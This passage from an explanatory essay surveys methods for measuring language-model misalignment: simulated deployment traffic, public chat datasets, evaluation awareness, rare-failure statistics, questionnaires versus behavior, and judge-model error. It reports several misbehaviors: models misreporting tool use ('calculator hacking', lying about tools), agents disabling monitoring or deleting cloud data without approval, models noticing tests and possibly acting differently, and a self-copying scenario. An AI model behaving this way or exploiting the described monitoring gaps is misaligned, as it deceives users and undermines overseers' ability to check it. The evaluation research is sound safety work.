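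Williams and colleagues ran this comparison as a formal test, scoring each forecast by how probable it made the observed count. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the test did not support the claim that simulation forecasts are more accurate overall. Many rates had hardly changed from one model to the next, and in those categories the previous model's rate was already a good forecast. The simulation scored better in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

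Simulation did much better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In the forbidden-content categories for which Challenging Prompts also offered a prediction, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54 percent). The simulation's accuracy was still 84 percent when Williams and colleagues included all the tracked categories. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, which its prompts did not elicit from any of the four models. With small changes included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

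A company reading forecasts before a launch also doesn't know which rates will change. In eight of the GPT-5.4 categories, the forecast differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of those the real rate moved in the forecast direction. One of the five was lying about tools, where GPT-5.2's real rate was 65 per 100,000, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 198, and its real rate was 207. Williams and colleagues got their higher score by comparing one simulation with another, which cancels any bias the two share. A company should do the same.

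The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2's rate was 11 per 100,000. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

The simulation predicted exact rates more accurately than estimates from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories. The forecasts registered before release did not show a statistically significant advantage (p = 0.13). The revised forecasts did, but the advantage was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047) after correction of an error that had weakened the baseline, so Williams and colleagues do not treat that result as confirmatory.

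Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' audit for new kinds of misbehavior found it in a later simulation of that deployment. No other new kind of misalignment appeared in the traffic they studied. Finding one fairly common behavior is little evidence of how well the audit would find others.

### Environment, traffic and the calendar

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the live product or because users send the new model different messages than they sent the old one. To measure these errors separately, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own traffic, so any systematic gap between the simulated and real rates came from the environment. They then compared this simulation with the original one, which used openings from GPT-5.2's traffic. Both simulations used the same environment, so the gap between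 them measured the effect of the traffic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that serves real users, and they have since fixed it. The same weights and messages produced different behavior in a slightly different setting, so a complete record of the context has to include the software and tools around the model.

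Misbehavior rates also depend on when the conversations are sampled. For the median category, rates varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation came from edits to the system prompt and other adjustments during the deployment, rather than from users. A difference between one model's September traffic and another's December traffic may therefore be partly due to the month. Williams and colleagues sampled openings from long windows to average out seasonal variation, but they now think the most recent traffic might have been a better choice.

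Agents, which work through long tasks with tools, are the hardest case. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues used another AI model to simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent with them. A model that couldn't tell the difference would do so 50 percent of the time.

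OpenAI has since used the method on a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the final turn of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval, and Sol received 73. Because both models started from identical openings, a difference in their users cannot explain the gap. However, the tasks came from one company's employees.

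### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers cannot see a company's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether WildChat could substitute for those logs. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior in the new replies with those in real ChatGPT traffic.

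The correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for private traffic, though the two figures cover slightly different models and categories. In Williams and colleagues' own comparison, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent traffic. WildChat also identified the better of two models 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its conversations are two to three years old, but they still gave useful results and elicited GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate.

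WildChat is weakest for the kinds of use that have changed most. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks as for the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have only one or two user messages, and 3 percent contain only a greeting. Researchers can learn little from such a set about how a model behaves forty steps into a coding task.

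A public sample lets researchers give many companies' models the same openings, which private logs rarely allow. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios. Ranking those models by their WildChat results and by their Petri scores gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations may reveal a disposition that also governs high-stakes behavior, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults such as overcompliance and poor handling of uncertainty. If the second explanation is right, the correlation would provide little evidence about rare and dangerous behavior.

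### When the model can tell that it is a test

In studies of people, reactivity means any change that measurement itself causes in the participant. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues looked for it in 151 students who answered questionnaires three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Over time the students answered faster and their ratings varied less, probably because they got used to the scale, but few changed their behavior.

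A model that starts each conversation without memory can react to a probe only within the conversation that contains it. The closest counterpart to people's reactions to being studied is therefore evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. In the first, a separate copy of the model classified each transcript as a test or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The traditional tests were recognizable from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It labeled 5.1 percent of simulated deployments as tests,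 almost the same rate as for real conversations.

The second measure was how often the model reasoned in its chain of thought that someone was testing its alignment. It did so in 0.018 percent of real conversations and 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from traditional alignment tests. The third measure was how often the model engaged in metagaming, or reasoning about how its reply would be graded or monitored. It did so in 0.12 percent of real conversations and 62 to 76 percent of samples from the same tests. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

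If nearly every conversation in a test looks like a test, the variation between them reflects how the model behaves when tested. A developer could measure that variation precisely and still learn little about ordinary use. How much this matters depends on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one earlier study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests, and another in which openly stated awareness of being tested had little effect on behavior. But OpenAI reports that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

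The direction of the effect is also unpredictable. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects a test might behave well because someone is watching, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Researchers therefore cannot correct a test result with a fixed adjustment for test awareness.

Telling a model that it is live doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose system prompt described a real deployment still put the probability of a test at 15 to 55 percent. A model may also suspect a test without saying so, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges in its comparison of tests with live traffic. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activity of six models.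 Given one prompt of each kind, it would pick out the test prompt more than 70 percent of the time. The classifier may be detecting the style of the prompts, and its success doesn't show that the models use the same signal.

Sampling from real use removes the cues in a test's format that could help a model recognize it, but the task itself can also contain such cues. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes the two kinds of cue by comparing test transcripts with the institute's own everyday use of a coding agent. It notes that many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice. A capable model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, and a sample of ordinary traffic would contain no such task for comparison.

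The close match between simulated and real traffic may also not last. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Both models saw the same openings and the same kind of simulated tools, so Astra was either better at noticing the simulation or more likely to mention it. When OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Awareness is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but this filtering could not remove tasks in which a model was aware without saying so.

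### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose a model runs through *n* independent conversations and a certain failure never occurs. The failure may still have some small rate *p*. The chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives *np* = 3.0, so the highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95 percent confidence, is:

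upper limit = 3 / *n*

If 100,000 sampled conversations contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.003 percent. Equivalently, Sheahan and Carroll note that a failure with a true rate of about 0.003 percent has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. A service with ten million conversations a day could therefore pass such a test and still produce 300 failures daily.

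The formula assumes that the conversations are independent and that the grader never misses a failure. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles, and similarities between one user's conversations raise it further. Running 1,000 openings 100 times each doesn't produce 100,000 independent conversations, because a failure that depends on a different opening can't appear.

Finding a failure that nobody is looking for takes more data than ruling out a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehavior once it had occurred ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds at once and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them. Under these conditions, the detection threshold for a sample of about 700,000 was about 0.003 percent, or 20 expected occurrences. For a single known failure, the 3/*n* rule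 gives a limit of 0.0004 percent for the same sample.

Random sampling is unlikely to catch still rarer behavior. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Stratified sampling can help when researchers have some idea where the failures are. They divide the traffic into groups, or strata, take extra conversations from the riskier ones, and weight each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. Suppose tools fail in 1 percent of conversations, and the model does something destructive in one in 1,000 of those and one in a million of the rest. The overall rate is about 1.1 in 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one case on average, and none a third of the time.

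Now suppose the researchers take 50,000 conversations with tool failures and 50,000 without. They should see about 50 cases in the first group and probably none in the second. The weighted estimate is:

0.01 × (50 / 50,000) + 0.99 × (0 / 50,000) = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The standard error is now about 14 percent of the estimate, whereas in the random sample it was nearly as large as the rate itself. However, finding no failures in the second group's 50,000 conversations rules out only rates above 0.006 percent, twice the limit for the full random sample, and this group makes up nearly all the traffic. Stratifying gives a much better estimate of a danger the researchers already suspect, but a weaker guarantee about everything else.

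Reweighting also requires knowing how likely each conversation was to enter the sample. Challenging Prompts doesn't include these probabilities, so Williams and colleagues had to fit a curve for each category to the results of three earlier models to turn its results into forecasts. For help with nonviolent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts and the curve predicted 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. They propose stratified sampling for future versions of their method, but warn that it would still miss dangers that arise only when a new model has abilities or tools that the old conversations give it no reason to use.

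### Excluded traffic and single replies

Williams and colleagues' main sample contains only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It leaves out Temporary Chats, a mode for conversations that users don't want kept in their history. It also excludes business accounts, OpenAI employees, the coding product, all traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, which the team's software could not process.

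In experience sampling, missing reports distort the results most when people skip them for reasons related to what the study measures, such as feeling too upset to answer. Privacy exclusions can cause the same problem. Someone who wants to discuss an affair or a suicidal thought has more reason than most to choose a temporary chat, so the conversations in which a bad reply would do the most harm may be underrepresented. The sample also excludes conversations in other companies' software, which often has its own system prompt, so it provides little evidence of how much a company's instructions can change the model's behavior. A larger sample would not fix either gap. The rates describe consumer ChatGPT conversations without files, among users who agreed to share them, and applying them to a hospital's chatbot would require evidence from the hospital.

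Even for the traffic it covers, the simulation cannot show whether context or chance caused a failure, because each opening gets only one reply from each model. If 100 of 100,000 replies contain a dangerous instruction, the forecast is the same whether every opening carries a small risk or 100 openings produce the instruction every time. Sampling a second reply to each of the 100 failed openings would distinguish the two cases. Almost none would fail again if the risk were spread across all openings, while all would if those openings always produced the instruction.

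Some of the necessary data already exists. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversation openings from its own traffic, so each opening has two replies from the same model, one simulated and one from live use. They compared only the overall failure rates. If the same openings failed in both sets more often than expected by chance, that would be direct evidence that the context was responsible, although differences between the simulated and live environments could hide part of the effect.

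## What each probe records: questionnaires, actions and graded transcripts

To compare replies, a researcher has to score them, and the scoring method affects every variance calculated from the scores. Diary studies mostly get their scores by asking participants to describe themselves. In Lindner and colleagues' study, nobody checked whether people who moved the slider toward "talkative" were talking. Psychologists accept self-reports because they cannot observe hundreds of people all day, and because people know things about their own moods that an observer does not.

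Neither reason applies easily to models. A log already holds everything the model wrote, and it is far from clear that a model knows anything about its own behavior that an outsider could not work out. Researchers have tested self-reports on models anyway, because a questionnaire costs much less than a behavioral test. The alternatives are to give the model a task and record what it does, or to grade the transcript of a past conversation.

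### Agreeing with opposite statements

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models 29 tests designed for people. The tests covered personality and attitudes to risk, and included questionnaires and behavioral tasks such as choosing between gambles. The researchers presented each item in a new conversation, so no answer could influence the next. They compared the models' results with earlier results from 20,993 people on the personality items and 1,507 on the risk items.

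The study depends on how psychologists key questionnaire items. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism because agreeing with it raises the score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing with it lowers the score. An anxious person will agree with the first and disagree with the second, but someone who tends to agree with any statement will agree with both. Psychologists call this kind of habit a response bias, and another example is a tendency to disagree with everything.

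Meyer and colleagues write each answer as a sum:

*x* = *m* + *k*(*θ* − *m*) + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the answer, *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *θ* is the respondent's level of the trait, *b* is the response bias and *ε* is noise. The key *k* is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item, so reversing an item reverses the trait's effect on the answer without changing the effect of the bias.

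On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, a model with a trait level of 4 and no bias will average 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse items. A model with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 will average 4 on both. A questionnaire with only forward items gives the two models the same score. With both kinds of item, half the difference between the two averages is the trait's distance from the midpoint (1 for the first model, 0 for the second). Half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias (0 for the first, 1 for the second).

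The same reasoning shows what makes a whole panel of respondents differ. Apart from noise, a respondent's forward average is *θ* + *b* and the reverse average is 2*m* − *θ* + *b*. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages across respondents is:

covariance = variance of *b* − variance of *θ*

When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, so the correlation between the two is negative. When respondents differ mainly in bias, both averages rise and fall together, so the correlation is positive. Bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*) / 2 of the differences between respondents, where *ρ* is the correlation.

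For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias had a share of 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across the Big Five traits, the shares were 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but without them the correlations were still positive, at 0.55 to 0.74. Among the 46 models with public weights, larger ones were only slightly less biased, and the trend was not statistically significant. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the rest but still more biased than the average person.

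### A high ICC from a habit of answering

The bias was stable within each model, particularly within a single questionnaire, and it ran in different directions in different models. Those are the conditions for a high ICC. Meyer and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so their study contains no variation from one conversation to the next, but the effect is easy to work out. Suppose the models' trait levels have a variance of 0.16, their biases have a variance of 0.84, and each model's score varies between conversations with a variance of 0.25:

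Forward items only: ICC = (0.16 + 0.84) / (0.16 + 0.84 + 0.25) = 0.8

Balanced items: ICC = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.25) = 0.39

When a questionnaire has only forward items, the models appear to have strong, lasting personalities, although only 13 percent of the variation comes from the trait. On a balanced questionnaire, the bias cancels out and the ICC falls by half.

Psychologists often take agreement among a test's items as a sign that the test measures something real. For models, Meyer and colleagues could predict this agreement almost entirely from the proportion of reverse-keyed items. The correlation across the 29 instruments was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of reliability on which 1 is perfect, was 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, but around zero and sometimes negative on balanced ones. A researcher could therefore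 get a particular result by choosing which items to include. For example, a model that disagrees with everything will look calm on the forward-keyed items for neuroticism and anxious on the reverse-keyed ones.

Rewording a question reveals a model's lean toward "yes" or "no" only if the new wording reverses the question. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measured how strong the case for an action has to be before a model answers that it should act. Under each of five rephrasings that kept the meanings of "yes" and "no", at least 15 of 16 models had a cautious threshold. Under three reversed wordings, such as asking whether the action would be a mistake, only seven models always stayed on the same side, and four always switched. Researchers also cannot correct every model by the same amount, because *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found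 that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

Some of what Meyer and colleagues call bias may come from models responding to the content of the questions. Many personality items assume a body or a social life, as in "I like to go to parties". A model that denies having feelings might disagree both that it worries and that it keeps its cool, and the equation would count this as a bias toward disagreeing. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) explores this possibility by looking for items on which models disagree more when they answer as themselves than when they imitate a typical person. It adds that imitating a typical person might make answers more uniform on any subject, so the comparison cannot show whether this explanation is right. The same pattern also appeared in the behavioral tasks, where differences in how models describe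 their inner lives could not explain it.

Behavioral tasks therefore need balancing too. If option B is always the riskier gamble, a model that prefers the letter B will look like a risk-taker. A sycophancy test has the same flaw if agreeing with the user's false claim always means answering "yes". The test should also include false claims where agreeing means answering "no", and the researcher should check that the model agrees with the user in both cases.

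### What a model reports and what it does

Balanced items remove one error, but even a questionnaire free of response bias could fail to predict behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models' answers to questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control with their risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy, measured in separate sessions. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. Models told to be an agreeable character rated themselves much more agreeable but became no more sycophantic.

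Several of the same researchers later argued that this had been an unusually hard test. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.2. Questions about a specific intention predict them better, with a correlation of about 0.47. For example, asking people whether they intend to exercise three times next week predicts their exercise better than asking whether they are conscientious. The earlier study also ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so a model could not see its answers during the task.

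The new study used 11 models and changed both features of the design. It used a Big Five questionnaire along with questions based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which predicts an action from a person's attitude toward it, the social pressure they feel, their sense of control and their intention. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in half of the comparisons and in separate conversations in the other half.

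There were four tasks:

- **Risk-taking.** The model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties.
- **Sycophancy.** The model answered a moral dilemma, saw a conflicting opinion and answered again. The score was how often it changed its answer.
- **Honesty.** The model answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review.
- **Implicit bias.** The model matched words with social groups, in a text version of a test that psychologists use to detect stereotypes.

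Each task had two versions of the questions, each about a different policy. For sycophancy, one version asked about using independent judgment and the other about deferring when uncertain. The researchers ran each version under 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt, which gave 54 observations per model. They then calculated the correlation between reports and actions within each model and combined the results across models.

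| Task | Report with action, same conversation | Report with action, separate conversations | Reports across the two set-ups | Actions across the two set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

In a shared conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking about as well as people's stated intentions predict what they do. In separate conversations, most of the link remained for honesty, but it disappeared for sycophancy. For implicit bias, the link was negative in both set-ups. The more strongly a model said it intended to avoid stereotypes, the more stereotyped its matches were.

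The Big Five questionnaire did not predict the models' behavior in either set-up, even though their answers to it were consistent. In the shared conversations, the ICCs for the five traits, which describe how well the models kept their order across settings, ranged from 0.83 to 0.96. The models' share of the total variance, which is closer to the ICC as defined earlier, was 0.24 to 0.52 on a rank-based measure. By either measure, the questionnaire distinguished the models from one another.

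Kocielnik and colleagues therefore argue that reports and behavior can agree when something outside the current conversation, such as training, shapes both. But only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive link in separate conversations when the researchers pooled the tasks. The researchers also call the honesty result provisional, because its two versions cover different ways of handling confidence rather than opposite ends of one scale. The finding of Han and colleagues still holds for broad traits.

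### Asking first can create the behavior

The last two columns of the table show why the link for sycophancy disappeared. The models' reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two set-ups, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behavior was unrelated, at −0.02. In a shared conversation, models that had just answered questions about independent judgment almost never changed their answer to the dilemma. In a separate conversation, several models changed it 75 to 100 percent of the time. For Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, behavior in the two set-ups correlated at around −0.9, close to a complete reversal.

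Psychologists call this effect priming. The models' answers were still in the context when they reached the dilemma. The questions had given them a reason to resist pressure rather than revealing an existing disposition to resist it, and that reason was absent from the next conversation. An audit that asked the questions before presenting the dilemma would have passed models that otherwise give in to almost anyone.

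Stereotyped matching barely changed, with a correlation of 0.98 across the two set-ups. So a questionnaire may distort some behaviors and not others, and the only way to know is to measure each behavior without the questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate sessions for any probe meant to predict how a model will behave in use.

However, a model that answers a questionnaire in a new conversation has no access to the argument with an angry user that the researcher is studying, so the researcher cannot use its answers to track changes from one conversation to the next.

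A researcher can avoid both problems by copying the conversation at the chosen moment and asking the question only in the copy. The answer then reflects everything the user and model have written so far, and the original continues undisturbed. If the researcher has several probes, each can have its own copy, so their order doesn't matter. The researcher could also let the copy continue for a few turns after the question and compare it with replays of the original to see how much the question changed the rest of the conversation.

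### Whether self-reports are about the model at all

Even when a model predicts its behavior correctly, it may be describing what AI assistants in general tend to do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge. They used nine behavioral tests, each divided into conditions. In the test of sycophancy, for example, each condition was an academic subject, and the score was how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rate in each condition and calculated the correlation between its predictions and its behavior. The correlation measures how well a model can predict which conditions make it most likely to fail.

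Given only a description of each situation, models predicted their own rates with an average correlation of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions shown, gave 0.28, and the average of what other models predicted about themselves gave 0.35. The best predictor was the average measured behavior of the other models, at 0.53.

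Self-knowledge can help only where models differ, and on some tests they hardly did. On the academic ability test, for example, nearly all models found the same subjects hard. But on two tests of whether agents break the rules they are given, most of the reliable variation was specific to the model, and self-reports still correlated with behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08. Those tests involve long interactions, which are hard for anyone to predict from a description. Newer and larger models were no better at recognizing their own tendencies. The study's 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

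The only consistent effect of asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, was that they gave rates 15 percentage points lower for harmful behaviors. Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behavior. The models got better at predicting the behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described the models as they were before training.

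Studies disagree on whether models that rate themselves differently also behave differently. Kocielnik and colleagues report that they tend to, and suggest using questionnaires to choose between models. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, found little support for this in a larger set of models. They turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 realistic requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action, and compared what 25 models recommended with how those models rated themselves. In one request, the user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland but hadn't checked their savings. All ten people who considered the case preferred to wait, while Grok 4 advised booking at once.

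All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most of them recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch, because a rating on a seven-point scale has no natural equivalent as a percentage, and the comparison used only scenarios on which people were divided. Stronger evidence is that a model's self-rating often failed to predict how it would rank against the others. Similarly, *AgentHabit* found that for only about half of the 23 kinds of behavior it tested, a model's account of what it typically does matched what it did most often.

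### From described situations to actions

Asking for advice is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, but the model is still responding to a description. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such responses may not carry over to agents. They contrast two versions of the same situation. In one, a short prompt tells a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. In the other, an agent receives a stream of office messages about lunch, fire safety and new research. One email mentions that a new model is coming, but nobody points out what this means or lists the options.

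A model answering a question about a situation receives different input and has different actions available than a model acting in that situation as an agent, and only the agent must respond to the consequences of its actions. The software around an agent may also prompt it to plan or give it notes from earlier steps. A model could answer the question perfectly but fail to recognize the situation in a stream of messages, or recognize it and act differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out when they ran as agents. They call this evidence preliminary and treat the general question as open.

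One possible explanation is that a model's self-descriptions and its actions depend on different patterns of internal activity. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) identifies directions in that activity that change a model's questionnaire answers, and others that change how much risk it takes. The two sets of directions are nearly at right angles, so shifting the activity along one set should have little effect on what the other controls. If the same is true of other behaviors, training could make a model describe itself as more cautious without making it act more cautiously.

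For safety-relevant behavior, the best record is usually of what the model did. Software can easily record some actions, such as whether an agent deleted a file. But simple checks can't detect whether a reply encouraged a delusion or flattered a user, so someone has to read the transcript.

### The judge as a source of variation

A judge, an AI model that grades transcripts against a written rubric, can read far more of them than people could. Because it grades after the conversation has ended, it cannot influence the behavior it measures. But its errors become part of the data. Suppose the variance in some behavior is 2 between models' averages and 8 between conversations with the same model, which gives an ICC of 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. If random grading errors add a variance of 10, the ICC falls to 2 / (2 + 8 + 10), or 0.1, and the models look half as distinctive even though their behavior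 hasn't changed.

Random error of that size is plausible. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models score the same answers 50 times each. Differences between a judge's scores for identical text accounted for 42 percent of the variance in scores for GPT-4o-mini and 23 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. These are small, older models, and averaging several grades of each transcript easily reduces the error.

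Averaging does not correct a judge that is consistently wrong. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), scores varied about 13 times as much between different judges as between two runs of the same judge. A researcher who grades everything twice with one judge and finds close agreement has therefore checked only the smaller source of error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that reliability coefficients depend partly on how much the graded transcripts differ from one another. The researcher needs transcripts with known correct grades to find out whether a judge is accurate, and has to vary the rubric's wording to find out whether the judge's decisions depend on it.

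In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge matters in a safety test for which no correct grades exist. Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An auditor plays the user and tries to draw out unsafe behavior, the target responds, and a judge grades the conversation on a five-point severity scale. The researchers converted the grades to a score from 0 to 100. They ran each of eight Norwegian scenarios ten times for every permitted combination of target, auditor and judge. Half the targets were ordinary models, and half were versions with their ability to refuse requests removed.

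The target, which is the model under test, had the largest effect on the safety scores, with a partial eta squared of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial eta squared is the variance due to one factor divided by the sum of that variance and the unexplained variance, so the three figures are not shares of one total and add up to more than 1. If the factors did not overlap, the target would account for about 39 percent of the total variance, the auditor for 14 percent and the judge for 12 percent, with 36 percent unexplained.

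A judge that is equally strict with every model does little harm to a comparison, because its strictness cancels out when the researcher subtracts one model's score from another's. Gautam and colleagues think that much of the judge's effect in their study was of this kind. The auditor's effect did not cancel, because a very strong auditor pushed all the safe models toward low scores and erased the differences between them. Some judge errors don't cancel either. Judges tend to prefer longer replies and text like their own, as *MARO* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work. A judge with those preferences would consistently favor a wordy model or a model closely related to it, and this error would add to the between-model variance and look the same as a real difference in disposition.

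Some judges also miss serious failures. Gautam and colleagues compared several judges with a GPT-5 model. The smallest judge gave a mild or passing grade to 44 percent of the conversations that GPT-5 had rated as serious failures. Two larger judges did so for about 10 percent, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4 percent when it graded them again. GPT-5 is also just a judge, so these figures measure agreement with its grades rather than accuracy.

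Scores also changed from run to run. For ordinary models, the score from one run differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points. The 0.9 figure is too low, because those nine runs were also in the ten-run average. If single runs are off by about 8.3 points, the average of ten new runs would typically differ from the long-run score by nearly 3 points. That is precise enough to detect a difference of 14 points between two models, but not one of 2 or 3.

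In other data, judges can account for most of the variance in grades. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) examined grades from AILuminate, a benchmark on which judges decide whether replies are safe or unsafe. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, and all the effects involving judges together for 73 percent. This result differs from SimpleAudit's partly because the two studies varied different things. Gautam and colleagues included targets they knew to be unsafe, whereas the AILuminate analysis compared individual replies. The more similar those replies are in safety, the larger the share of the variance that comes from disagreement between judges.

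When a behavior is rare, a judge's false flags can outnumber the real cases. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, and the judge catches every case but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. In 100,000 conversations, it will flag about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. If the errors are random, replaying the flagged conversations will clear most of the false flags. But if something in the context causes them, such as medical language, the judge may flag every replay of a harmless conversation, and the model will appear to fail reliably in medical contexts. Only a check by another judge or a person would show that the grading was wrong.

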